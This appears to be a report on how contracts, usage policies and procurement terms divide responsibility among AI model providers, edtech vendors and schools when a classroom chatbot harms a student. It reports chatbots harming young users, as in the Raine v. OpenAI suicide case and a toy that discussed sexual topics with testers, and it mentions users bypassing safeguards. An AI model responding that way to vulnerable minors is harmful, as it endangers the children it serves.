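# Dividing responsibility between model provider, edtech vendor and school when AI harms a student

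## The three parties and what each can control

Schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to tutor students, mark essays, translate worksheets, plan lessons and watch for signs of distress. Much of this software runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce fluent answers to whatever a user types. Most education companies cannot afford to train such a model, so they pay to use another company's, build a product on it and sell that product to schools.

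A classroom chatbot usually involves three parties. The model provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains the model and offers it to other businesses. The vendor builds the educational product. The school, which here also means a district, university or public authority, picks the product and gives students access to it. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) chart the links among about 9,700 organisations in the AI industry. They call a party "upstream" if it supplies something that another party's AI work depends on, and they warn that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations jointly produce and deploy a system. A harmed student therefore faces three organisations, each of which had only part of the power to prevent the harm.

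### One message, from the student and back

In an invented case, a thirteen-year-old is practising fractions at nine in the evening with a chatbot that her maths teacher assigned. Between two exercises she types that she doesn't see the point of being here any more.

She reached the chatbot through her school account, which links her to a class and a teacher. The school may be able to decide whether the chatbot works at nine in the evening. SchoolAI's *Student Safety*, a help page from one of the larger vendors, describes a setting that limits student chat to fixed hours, such as 8 a.m. to 4 p.m., but only one of SchoolAI's plans includes it.

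Her message goes to the vendor's servers, where the application adds the conversation so far and instructions, hidden from her, to act as a patient maths tutor and keep to the task. Some products do more at this stage. OpenAI's *SchoolAI builds an AI platform that empowers teachers* (2025) describes a system that passes every student input through dozens of specialised steps, which call models, other tools or safety checks before an answer comes back.

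Safety screening can run alongside tutoring. MagicSchool, a vendor with 13,000 schools and districts on its platform, explained its method in an interview published by its supplier, Anthropic, *MagicSchool on building a safety layer for millions of student conversations*. The application sends each student message to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 with a prompt that asks only whether the words point to self-harm or mental distress. A separate Claude-powered tool writes the reply that the student reads, so one message can go to a model provider twice.

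Both trips go through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software call another's. The provider's computers run the model on the text, and the model's training influences whether the answer shows concern, suggests a helpline or goes straight back to fractions. The provider may also keep a copy. By default, OpenAI holds prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that vendors send a scrambled identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can trace repeated misuse to one person without receiving a name.

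The reply returns through the vendor's application, which can check, store and display it. If the screening flagged the message, MagicSchool's software alerts the teacher inside the app. Administrators control whether they also get an email, and the rest of the process varies by district. The teacher may well not have the app open at nine in the evening. Some districts pay another company whose staff review flagged messages after hours, and a school can pause the chat rooms once class ends.

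### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and replies as they pass through, and afterwards if it keeps logs; seldom the student's name or circumstances | The model's training and built-in safeguards; conditions for vendors that serve minors; audits; suspension of a vendor's account |
| Vendor | Whole conversations, account and class data, flagged messages, patterns across many schools | Choice of model; hidden instructions; filters and their sensitivity; age settings and defaults; logging and alerts |
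| School | The transcripts and alerts that the product displays; the student herself and her history | Choice of tool; which students get it, and when; who receives alerts; supervision; the response, including any grade or penalty |

Contracts and settings change what each party can control. MagicSchool says that Anthropic and OpenAI both certify that it operates with "zero data retention", meaning that the provider does not keep the content of messages in its logs. This protects children's privacy but leaves the provider with little to review when a conversation has gone wrong. OpenAI makes customers who choose this arrangement responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any moderation and reporting that the law requires. It also offers a version that keeps automated safety checks running. Zero data retention is probably the right tradeoff for children's messages, but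 it leaves more of the monitoring to the vendor.

A model provider's strongest control over a vendor is the power to suspend its account. Anthropic, for example, asks organisations whose products let minors talk directly to its models to add safeguards such as age checks, filtering and monitoring. It audits these organisations periodically and may suspend an account with a high violation rate. Suspension would cut off every school that uses the product, including the careful ones.

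Vendors make finer choices, such as how readily to alert a teacher. SchoolAI tells teachers that its alerts err on the side of caution, that some will be harmless "by design", and that an alert is "not a verdict". MagicSchool worried more about teachers learning to ignore false alarms. It reports a threefold cut in false alarms, but doesn't give the original rate or the number of real cases the new system misses. Either policy is defensible, and in both cases the vendor's decision sets how many alarms a teacher has to sort through.

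A vendor's age limit can also differ from the model provider's. MagicSchool's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no minimum age for the student platform as long as an educator assigns and monitors it, and contrasts this with ChatGPT's minimum of 13. A nine-year-old may therefore use a company's technology through a vendor even though the company would not let her use its own chatbot. Settings of this kind are at issue in the lawsuits over Google's school Chromebooks.

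### Other arrangements

Edtech vendors typically rent their AI models, and often use several. MagicSchool uses models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Adobe, and experiments to match them to tasks. CoGrader, which marks student work, relies mainly on OpenAI but also uses Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. It sends them the question, the rubric and the student's answer without personal details. Khan Academy's *Subprocessors Overview*, a list of the companies that process personal data on its behalf, names five suppliers of AI features. One of them, OpenRouter, is a broker that passes requests to other companies' models. If a reply from such a product harms a student, someone has to identify the model that wrote it before anyone can blame the model's maker.

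Sometimes one company is both model provider and vendor. Education Week (2025) reported that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT for Teachers, a workspace that the company says will help districts meet federal student-privacy requirements. The first two rows of the table then apply to the same firm, which has no separate model supplier to blame.

A school can also do the vendor's job itself. CRPE, a research centre, describes Vertex, a study platform that students in California's San Ramon Unified School District built around their own class materials. Whoever builds such a tool writes the instructions, sets the filters and keeps the logs, but usually still uses a model provider's model. Under the EU AI Act, building one can change a school from a deployer (the user of a system) into an AI Act provider (the party that develops it or puts its name on it).

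A student may also open a consumer chatbot at home, with no school contract. The teacher sees no transcript and gets no alert, and the school can do little beyond teaching and setting rules. *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026), from the non-profit curriculum reviewer EdReports, found that tutoring and translation products are the least likely to go through formal adoption. Many are free, and families usually buy the rest. On school equipment, a monitoring company may be a fourth party. Education Week (2026) covered an analysis of student AI use by Securly, which sells such monitoring. Its chief executive said that 80% of conversations stay within a district's policies once the district has set some, which leaves one in five outside them.

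### How often schools know which model is inside

*AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety per cent reported that teachers in their school were using generative AI by June 2025, up from 6% three years earlier. Yet 58% of the schools had no written policy on AI, and 76% had no licence or contract for AI tutoring. Students mostly use AI for homework help and writing, so much of their use is probably on products that no school chose, though a school might license a general chatbot and not count it as tutoring.

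Nobody has a good figure for the share of these products that run on someone else's model, partly because vendors often don't disclose it. *Opening the Book* (Quay-de la Vallee and Thakur, 2025), a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, says only that many do, and that the underlying model's weaknesses may carry through to the product. The report scored the public information of more than 100 education technology companies on eight elements, including the underlying model, with up to two points for each. The average score was 4 out of 16.

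Many edtech vendors do not disclose which AI model their products use. Angela Chen, a Stanford instructor, reviewed 50 AI tools for American schools and found that four in five had never disclosed their model, according to Toczauer's *Why Schools Need to Ask Which AI Model Powers Their EdTech Tools*. EdReports examined ten companies in 2026, and none of those that make tutoring and writing tools clearly named the model on its own site. An outside search identified the model for two of them. Most of the ten implied on their product pages that the AI was their own, though their privacy policies or technical documents sometimes revealed a licensed model. *We'll Fix It Later* (Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) audited 48 platforms and found that a third made no meaningful disclosure about AI, despite having visible AI features.

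These studies measure what companies publish, and a district may learn more by asking them directly. The USC Rossier School of Education's 2026 question list tells school buyers to ask, among other questions, which foundation model the system relies on and who is liable if the AI goes wrong. The answers can become outdated. Toczauer reports that vendors routinely switch models after a contract begins and that no existing framework requires them to tell the district.

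### The main harms

- A chatbot responds badly to a student who mentions self-harm, or no adult learns of it in time.
- Software wrongly marks honest work as cheating, and the school punishes the student.
- A grading, risk-scoring or placement tool treats some groups of students worse than others.
- A safety filter raises an alarm over an innocent message, and adults act on it.
- A company leaks student data or uses it for something that nobody agreed to.

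What each party can control depends on the type of harm. Quay-de la Vallee singled out false accusations of cheating as a serious threat in Route Fifty's *New tool aims to help schools vet AI tech in education* (2025). Such an accusation does most of its damage only when someone at the school believes the software. Biased placement is harder for a school to notice, because each decision can look reasonable. In *How Districts Can Align AI with Students' Civil Rights* (2026), Burch, Byon and colleagues give the example of placement tools that learned mostly from English text and so misjudge bilingual students. They surveyed leaders in 27 large urban districts, and only about half had any procedure for checking an algorithm for bias. Data leaks can happen without any AI. Nair and Greenstadt recall the breach at the software company Illuminate Education, which exposed the records of more than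 800,000 New York City students.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about these harms often go wrong because people use "responsibility" to mean four different things. A duty to prevent harm covers what a party ought to do beforehand, such as testing the filter and watching the alerts. Legal liability is whether a court or regulator can hold a party to account afterwards under a legal rule that applies to it. Some rules apply to a manufacturer even when nobody was careless. Financial responsibility is about who finally pays, and an indemnity (a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims), a liability cap, an insurance policy or a bankruptcy can shift that loss away from the party that lost in court. Moral blame is what people deserve for what they knew and did, and no contract can transfer it.

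Suppose the alert about the girl studying fractions reached the teacher's app within seconds, but the teacher didn't open it until the next morning, after the girl had come to harm. The vendor's screening worked. The school had left the chatbot on at night with nobody watching the alerts, which looks like the easiest failure to prevent. A court still might not hold the school liable, because the law shields many public bodies from some claims. If the parents sued the vendor instead and won, the contract might let the vendor recover the money from the school. The parents might well blame the teacher, even though the teacher chose neither the product nor its hours.

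Companies' own statements about responsibility mostly concern the first meaning. Anthropic tells developers that they are responsible for appropriate safeguards on their own deployment, while it monitors use of its API and enforces its policies. Nair and Greenstadt interviewed 12 education technology workers about privacy, who described developers relying on cloud companies' default settings, schools relying on vendors' documents and users relying on the school. Relying on others seemed sensible to each group, but it left protecting the student as no one person's job. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the market that EdReports and others describe. Statements like Anthropic's divide work between two businesses and don't settle whether a student could recover anything from either.

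## What the model provider's terms pass on to the vendor

Before a vendor can send a student's message to a model, it must accept the model provider's business terms, usually by clicking a button or starting to use the service. Those terms incorporate a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model and what they may do only under certain conditions. Large vendors can try to negotiate, but small ones get the standard text, which the provider can change. Anthropic, for example, can make most changes by posting them just 30 days in advance.

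The three big providers revise these documents often. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of companies' terms, dates OpenAI's current Services Agreement to 1 January 2026, Anthropic's commercial terms to 17 June 2025 and Anthropic's Usage Policy to 12 November 2026. OpenAI's newest usage policies took effect on 20 November 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Usage policies, November 2026; Services Agreement, May 2025 edition (replaced in January 2026) | Usage Policy, November 2026; Commercial Terms, June 2025 | Gemini API Additional Terms, May 2024; same age rule in the May 2025 edition |
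| Products for minors | Allowed with a parent's or guardian's consent; no age-inappropriate content | Allowed with extra safeguards, and users must know they are talking to AI | Barred if the product targets under-18s or is likely to reach them |
| High-stakes education decisions | No automation without human review | Review by a qualified person, and the student must know that AI was involved | Nothing specific in these terms; a separate Prohibited Use Policy applies |
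| Duties on the vendor | Answers for all activity under its account; solely responsible for judging and using output | Answers for all activity under its account; judges whether output suits the use; warns users that it may be wrong | Answers for its own use of output and for use by anyone it shares output with |
| Warranty | The service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is", with no promise of accuracy or fitness for a purpose | Warns of inaccurate or offensive output |
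| Liability cap | Twelve months' payments, with exceptions | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions | Not in these terms; Google's general API terms also apply |
| Provider covers vendor for | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Not in these terms |
| Vendor covers provider for | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach | Claims related to its users' inputs or to a breach of the usage policy | Not in these terms |

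ConductAtlas also publishes an automated summary of OpenAI's 2026 agreement, which lists the same twelve-month cap and intellectual property indemnity as the May 2025 edition.

### Conditions for products that children use

Google has the strictest rule. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbid developers to put the API in any website or app that is directed at, or likely to be used by, people under 18, and Google kept this wording in May 2025. Read literally, this rules out every student-facing chatbot in an ordinary school. In *Will there be relaxation of Age requirement of Gemini api?*, Mochio described on Google's cloud forum a plan to build school apps for 14- to 18-year-olds, and a respondent pointed Mochio back to the age limit.

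It is less clear whether the age limit applies when a vendor uses the same models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. A reply to masachika in the forum thread *Question Regarding Age Restrictions for the Gemini API* said that it does, but the reply is not binding, and Google's 2024 terms state that they do not govern direct use of its cloud services. Vendors such as MagicSchool do name Google among their suppliers, but they may use its models only in tools for teachers or have a separate contract.

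The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's Services Agreement forbids customers to let minors use its services without consent from a parent or guardian. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) went further and barred customers from sending it the personal information of children under 13. A school vendor may never deal with parents directly, so it has to rely on the school to collect their consent, but the vendor is in breach if the school does not.

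OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) also prohibit anyone from using its services to expose minors to graphic self-harm content, promote unhealthy dieting to them or shame their bodies, among other things. Because OpenAI's own model writes a chatbot's replies, a vendor could be accused of exposing a child to a reply that it neither wrote nor saw. The ban is probably best read as covering products built for such a purpose and vendors that tolerate the content, but not one stray reply. OpenAI has not said this explicitly.

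In March, OpenAI gave developers ready-made safety policies on risks such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026). OpenAI called the policies a starting point and did not guarantee that they would keep teenagers safe.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that products serving minors "must comply" with a help article on safeguards, and the commercial terms make the policy part of the contract. The article's recommendations are therefore obligations, even though it only describes what organisations "should" do and what their measures "may include". The obligations are vague, since the article sets no standard for how good the age check or the filter has to be. Anthropic may also offer a child-safety system prompt, a set of standing instructions for the model. It leaves the choice of safeguards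 to vendors on the grounds that they are best placed to know how their users behave. That is true of a vendor with a safety team like MagicSchool's, but much less true of a two-person company.

### Grades, admissions and accusations

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models for serious decisions about students. OpenAI prohibits automating "high-stakes actions" in education without human review, and defines these as steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests. It does not say whether an essay mark or a place in a lower maths group qualifies.

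Anthropic requires human review and disclosure when AI is used to rank or reject applicants, grade an exam that decides admission or graduation (except multiple-choice tests), find a student guilty of academic misconduct, or suspend or expel a student. A qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it, and the student must be told clearly that AI was used. These requirements don't cover ordinary classwork marks or placement in a language-support programme, although a wrong placement can set a child back years. Anthropic also exempts the drafting and analysis that comes before a recommendation, so a vendor could argue that a cheating score is only analysis and that the teacher makes the finding.

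The duty recently expanded to cover more school products. In a 2025 update, Anthropic said its high-risk rules applied only to output the public saw, not to dealings between businesses. Many marking tools are sold to schools and seen only by staff, so the rules arguably did not cover them. The November 2026 policy covers anyone who uses Claude to make one of the listed kinds of recommendation.

The policies also give the human reviewer some of the responsibility. Anthropic makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of whatever is decided. In a school, that person is a teacher or an administrator who has no contract with Anthropic and may not know that its model is inside the product. The reviewer can learn about the rule only if the vendor writes it into its own terms or builds the review into its software.

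OpenAI also bans software that infers emotions in educational settings, except for medical or safety reasons, and Anthropic bans it generally, with the same exception. Screening messages for signs of distress probably fits the exception, but scoring how bored or attentive a class looks probably does not.

### From a condition to a claim

Suppose a vendor sells a cheating detector built on Claude and lets schools choose whether a teacher must approve its findings before they go on a student's record. One school turns the approval step off, and a student gets a misconduct record that nobody has reviewed.

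Anthropic requires that a qualified person review the finding and that the student know AI produced it. Neither happened, which is a breach. The school caused it, but that does not protect the vendor, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include the vendor's customers among its "Users", allow those users to use the model only in line with the policy, and make the vendor responsible for everything done under its account.

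Anthropic can then warn the vendor, or slow or suspend its access. To suspend access, it needs only a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules, and it owes the vendor nothing for the resulting losses. It can also end the contract for a material breach, after giving the vendor 30 days to fix it. Any of these steps might protect future students, but none repairs the record of the student who was wrongly accused.

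If that student sues Anthropic, the indemnity requires the vendor to defend the case and pay any judgment, as long as the case relates to use that broke the policy. The liability cap does not limit this obligation. The vendor can try to recover the loss from the school that changed the setting, if their contract allows it.

A vendor that breaches the terms can also lose some of its own protection. Anthropic withdraws its intellectual property indemnity to the extent that a claim arises from the vendor's breach. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) withdraw the cover for model output if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. This gives a vendor a reason to leave the filters on, though the protection concerns copyright, not injuries to students.

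Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, neither side can normally claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, from the other. That exclusion does not apply if the customer breaches the contract's restrictions, which include a ban on letting minors use the service without parental consent. A vendor that failed to get consent would therefore also be exposed to claims for indirect losses, though the twelve-month cap would still apply unless the claim involved gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an indemnity.

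### Indemnities without any breach

The indemnity extends beyond rule-breaking of the kind in the cheating example. Vendors using Anthropic's models must also cover claims related to their users' "Inputs", meaning whatever users submit to the model. If a child types that she doesn't see the point of being here any more, her message is an input, and a lawsuit over the model's reply is arguably related to it, even if the vendor followed every rule. OpenAI's 2025 wording more clearly covers such a lawsuit, because it includes claims related to the customer's application.

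The protection vendors get in return is narrow. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to cover the vendor against claims that the service or the model's output infringes copyright or another intellectual property right. A parent's claim that a model's reply harmed their child is not an intellectual property claim, so a vendor sued over that reply gets no indemnity from either company.

The vendor could still sue the provider for breach of contract, but it would have few grounds. Anthropic disclaims any warranty that its outputs are accurate or fit for a particular purpose. OpenAI's 2025 agreement warrants that the service will match its documentation, which might help a vendor if a documented safety feature failed. Even then, the cap limits recovery to what the vendor spent on the API in the past year, so a vendor that spent $40,000 could recover at most $40,000, however much it had to pay the family.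 It might recover less, because the provider would argue that money paid to a third party is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes.

A vendor may be able to contest the indemnity it owes the model provider. Anthropic's indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement. Ordinary carelessness in training or testing a model is not plainly on that list. But California law governs most of these contracts outside Europe, and courts there have traditionally read a general indemnity that doesn't mention negligence as not covering the protected party's own active negligence. A vendor could argue that testing a model poorly is active negligence. The public may never learn whether such an argument succeeds, because both companies send disputes with their customers to arbitration, which is usually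 private.

The pattern is common in the industry. TermScout, a company that analyses contracts, reported through Stanford's CodeX centre in March 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, while 33% offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (2024), an academic survey by Lilian Edwards and colleagues, is now mainly of historical interest. It examined the terms of a sample of generative AI providers of different sizes and countries between January and March 2023, and concluded that the companies were presenting themselves as neutral platforms, like search engines or social networks, although their systems write the content. OpenAI and Anthropic have since offered indemnities for copyright claims, but neither has offered a similar one for injuries.

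Schools that buy directly from a provider get somewhat better terms. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* drop the indemnity and the arbitration clause for public schools where state law forbids them, and state law governs the contract. However, a school may give access only to its own employees. The terms also cap liability at the greater of twelve months' fees or $100, so a teacher who pays nothing could recover no more than $100.

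### Whether anyone checks

OpenAI used to review applications before their public launch. According to its changelog, it stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, and in November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It now relies on automated and manual monitoring after applications launch. Its 2026 policies require prior approval for national security, law enforcement and intelligence uses, and for intermediaries that give others direct access to OpenAI's models, but not for ordinary classroom products.

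Anthropic promises periodic audits of products for minors and responds to problems in stages. It may first ask a vendor with a high violation rate to add the missing safeguards, then suspend or close the account if the vendor refuses or the violations continue. A vendor that skips age checks but attracts few violations may therefore never hear from Anthropic. That vendor has still broken the Usage Policy, and the indemnity applies if a student sues, so the provider can leave a weak product alone for years and still cite the breach after something goes wrong.

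Neither company discloses in its policies how many education vendors it has audited or suspended. Kevin Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), a study of 30 developers' policies, found 127 distinct restrictions but little information about how the developers enforced them. The 2026 policies do not provide much more information about enforcement.

The clearest public case of enforcement in a children's product involves a toy. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that a talking teddy bear running on an OpenAI model had discussed sexual topics with its testers. OpenAI then said it had suspended the toy's maker, FoloToy. The power to suspend evidently works, and OpenAI used it quickly, but an outside group found the problem when the toy was already on sale. School products may be harder to police this way, because outsiders can't simply buy and test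 them, and zero data retention leaves the provider with fewer messages to review.

### Where the terms stop

A contract binds the parties who agreed to it. Anthropic says that its Usage Policy applies to the end users of products that integrate Claude, which would include the girl practising fractions. She never saw the policy. Her school gave her an account with a vendor that had accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic can enforce the policy against the vendor and restrict her access through the vendor, but the liability cap and arbitration clause in those terms shouldn't reduce what she can claim from Anthropic in court.

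Some students accept the terms themselves, for instance when they open a consumer chatbot at home. In most American states, a minor can cancel a contract. California lets a person cancel most contracts made as a minor, either before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. English law also lets minors cancel contracts, with some exceptions for necessities and beneficial contracts. However, a company can argue that a student who keeps using a service can't reject its terms.

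The law also limits which liabilities a contract can exclude. California does not enforce terms that excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violation of the law, and its courts have refused to enforce advance releases for gross negligence. In the UK, no contract term or notice can exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. The companies therefore write their disclaimers to apply only as far as the law permits.

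Regulators can give a provider's exclusion more weight than a court would. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that clearly rules out high-risk use can avoid some duties towards a company that uses its system that way anyway.

### The terms as a defence in Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known attempt by a model provider to use its terms as a defense after a young person's death involved no vendor or school. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months, died by suicide. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and blamed it at least partly on his misuse of the product. It cited its consumer terms, which require a parent's permission for users under 18, prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and warn users not to treat its output as their only source of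 truth. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work. In an amended complaint the month before, the parents had accused OpenAI of loosening its rules on conversations about suicide in the year before he died.

OpenAI doesn't need a binding contract with Adam for this defence, so it avoids the rule about minors and contracts. It can offer the terms as evidence of what he was told, then argue that he was partly at fault for what followed. That argument has some merit where a user has deliberately worked to get past a safeguard, because a company can't anticipate every trick.

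The misuse defense has a serious weakness in California, where misuse defeats a product claim entirely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Less extreme misuse may reduce the damages. A company that bans self-harm in its terms has plainly foreseen that some users will raise the subject, and a company that requires parental permission expects teenage users. OpenAI's answer sets out only what the company hopes to prove, and a court may not accept it.

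The defence would be weaker still against a student using a school product, because she would not have accepted OpenAI's terms and her teacher would have told her to use the chatbot. But the vendor would have accepted the terms. If it had let her use the chatbot without a parent's consent, OpenAI could cite that breach in a claim against the vendor for the cost of defending the family's lawsuit and any damages the court awarded.

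## What the contract between vendor and school settles

A vendor that has to pay a model provider or a family will look at its contract with the school to see whether it can pass the loss on. Whether it can depends largely on how the product reached the classroom, because that usually decides whose terms apply and whether anyone negotiated them.

### How an AI tool gets into a school

A formal tender gives the school the most influence over the contract. The school publishes its requirements, vendors bid, and the winner signs a contract that the school's lawyers have drafted or at least read. Even then, a promise made in a sales demonstration may not bind the vendor. Many contracts contain an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed documents replace whatever the parties told each other earlier. A salesperson's promise that the chatbot always alerts a teacher therefore has to appear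 in the contract itself or in a bid that the contract expressly adopts.

Pilots usually run on the vendor's standard terms or a short letter. Stateline's *Schools spend billions on AI* (2026) describes one of the more careful pilots, in which Sumner County Schools in Tennessee tried an AI reading tool in one classroom for five days, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, and kept it afterwards. But in *Strategic AI Governance and Vendor Evaluation*, a presentation for the EDSAFE AI Alliance, Claver warns districts about free pilots that roll into expensive contracts with no way out. A whole district can then be bound by terms that nobody read closely for the trial.

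Renewal gives the school a second chance to ask for better terms, unless the contract renews automatically. MOREnet's *Developing an Internal Vetting Process* lists upcoming renewals, pilots and new purchases among the factors for deciding which products most urgently need a signed data agreement.

AI can also arrive as a new feature in a product that the school already uses. The old contract then applies without anyone signing a new one, though its drafters may never have thought about AI. In November 2026, Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI. Yu (2026) reported in *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* that Los Angeles Unified was reviewing the announcement.

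If a teacher signs up for a tool by clicking "I agree" on a website, the vendor's online terms are the only document. It is doubtful that they bind the school, since teachers rarely have authority to sign for a public body, but the school has no negotiated rights either. Districts cannot negotiate a contract for every digital tool available to them. The education company Instructure found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 such tools, Stateline reported.

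### San Diego's unnoticed grading tool

In the summer of 2023, San Diego Unified's board approved a contract with the textbook publisher Houghton Mifflin that included an AI tool that suggests grades for students' writing. The board approved the contract unanimously and without discussion, alongside more than 70 other items.

The board apparently learned of the tool a year later. A high school teacher, Jen Roberts, told the news site CalMatters that it saved her time and reduced burnout but sometimes gave students the wrong grade. Within a week, two board members said they hadn't known the district had signed a contract involving AI, and apparently none of their colleagues had either, according to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*. The district said it would try harder to tell the board about such details.

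The board's ignorance probably doesn't weaken the contract, because a district that approves a document can hardly complain later about a product listed in it. But the board lost its chance to ask how often the tool was wrong and to make teacher review a condition of the purchase. Alix Gallagher, of a Stanford centre on California education policy, told The Markup that school staff need to ask about supplementary materials and software updates, and that keeping up is "close to impossible". A clause requiring the vendor to list every AI feature, and to keep new ones turned off until the school agrees, would spare the school some of that work.

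### The clauses that decide who bears a loss

The wording in this table is invented, but several of the weak versions resemble the model providers' own terms.

| Clause | What it decides | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | What the vendor promises about the product | The service comes "as is" and its output may be wrong | The product performs as the bid described and meets a named safety standard; if not, the vendor fixes it within 30 days or refunds the fee |
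| Indemnity | Who pays when a third party, such as a parent, sues | The vendor covers copyright claims only | The vendor also covers claims that its product, or a supplier's model inside it, injured a student, discriminated or leaked data |
| Liability cap | The most that one side can recover from the other | Twelve months' fees, whatever happens | A fixed sum well above the fees, and no cap on injury, data breaches or the indemnity |
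| Insurance | Whether there is money behind the promises | "Commercially reasonable" cover | Named policies and amounts, no AI exclusion, and cover for three years after the contract ends |
| Audit | Whether the school can check | A summary of the vendor's own security report | A yearly inspection of logs and error rates by student group, and a right to suspend the product if it fails |
| Model change | Whether the tool the school tested is the one students use | The vendor may change the service at any time | 30 days' notice, new test results, and a right to refuse or leave with a refund |
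| Incident reporting | When the school hears about a problem | Notice of data breaches, as the law requires | Notice within 24 hours of a dangerous reply, a missed alert or a grading fault, with the logs preserved |
| Subcontractors | Whether the promises reach the model provider | The vendor may use subcontractors | The vendor names them, holds them to equivalent terms and answers for their failures as its own |

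A warranty helps a school recover its own loss, which is often just the price of a product that didn't work. When a family sues the school, the indemnity matters more. But a cap on the vendor's liability usually applies to the whole contract unless the contract lists exceptions, so a vendor can promise in one clause to defend the school against any lawsuit and in another limit what it must pay to the price of a year's subscription.

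The incident clause often covers too little. Vendors and schools are used to reporting data breaches, but a chatbot can give a distressed child a dangerous answer without any data breach. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* recommends sound clauses on audits, subcontractors and leaving a contract after a civil rights problem. But its clause on notification and vendor liability concerns security breaches, even though the memo describes a Baltimore County school where an AI camera mistook a bag of chips for a gun. A school should list in the contract the events it wants the vendor to report.

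Notice of a model change matters because test results apply only to the version tested. An AI grader that a district checked in August may mark differently in October if the underlying model has changed. Notice is of little use unless the school can also refuse the change or at least switch the feature off.

Large buyers can get better terms. Education Week reported that in September 2026 Microsoft became the first big AI developer to accept legally binding privacy and oversight standards for school AI licences, in a memorandum with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training body in New York. A district that wants to enforce those standards should still have them written into its own licence, since it did not sign the memorandum.

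### What a vendor can afford to promise

Suppose a district asks a vendor to cover every claim over a harmful reply, without a cap. The vendor could recover little from its model provider, so it would have to pay most of the cost from its own funds or insurance. A big publisher may accept that risk. A start-up may refuse, or it may sign because it could never pay anyway, which leaves the district with a contract that appears to protect it but doesn't.

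A vendor can't keep some other promises, however much the school pays. It can't keep a model running after the provider retires it, or admit a district's auditor to the provider's data centre. Under zero data retention, it can't produce the provider's log of a conversation. It can't give 60 days' notice of a change it learns about 30 days ahead. A school is better off asking for things the vendor controls, such as keeping its own record of conversations and repeating its safety tests before it switches models.

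Vendors sometimes cite the model provider's terms as a reason to promise nothing about the model, and schools shouldn't accept that. The vendor chose the model and can test it, replace it and charge for the risk. The school has no contract with the model provider, so if the vendor doesn't take responsibility for the model, the school has no contractual claim against anyone when the model fails.

State law also limits the contract terms American public schools can accept. In 1943 a Texas court held that a county's open-ended promise to indemnify a railway was void, because the state constitution barred the county from taking on a debt without providing the money to pay it. Other states restrict such promises through sovereign immunity, the rule that protects public bodies from many lawsuits, and some also restrict arbitration. Anthropic's exceptions for American public schools reflect these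 limits.

These limits protect the school at the vendor's expense. For example, if a school turns off teacher approval in the cheating detector, the vendor could owe its model provider an indemnity as a result. If state law bars the school from indemnifying the vendor in turn, the vendor may have to bear that loss itself.

### Standard documents that schools can borrow

Few districts can negotiate every clause for every product, so many start from a document that someone else has written.

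In the United States, the contract is usually the National Data Privacy Agreement of the Student Data Privacy Consortium. Districts and vendors have signed more than 222,000 of the consortium's standard agreements since 2016, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*. Once a vendor has made a general offer of the terms it agreed with one district, other districts can adopt them by signing a form. The current version, 2.2, dates from November 2025.

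Williams's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* sets strict rules for student data. The vendor may use the data only to provide its service and may not sell them or use them for targeted advertising. It must have a security audit every year and report a data breach within 72 hours of confirming it. These rules override the vendor's own terms on student data.

The articles don't cover who pays. They contain no indemnity, liability cap or insurance requirement. The separate service agreement settles that, and it may be just the vendor's online terms. EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard* also found that the NDPA never mentions AI or model training. The NDPA lets vendors use de-identified data to develop and improve their products, and a vendor could argue that this includes training a model on anonymised essays. A district that wants to forbid such training has to add its own clause.

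The rules on change favour the vendor. It can add new capabilities to a listed product by sending the school a notice, which becomes part of the agreement if the school doesn't object in writing within 30 days. The vendor doesn't appear to need to send a notice when it swaps the model behind an existing feature, as long as the product collects the same data. It must hold its subcontractors to equally strict data terms, but it can do this by clicking to accept their online terms, and a subcontractor that changes those terms has to notify only the vendor.

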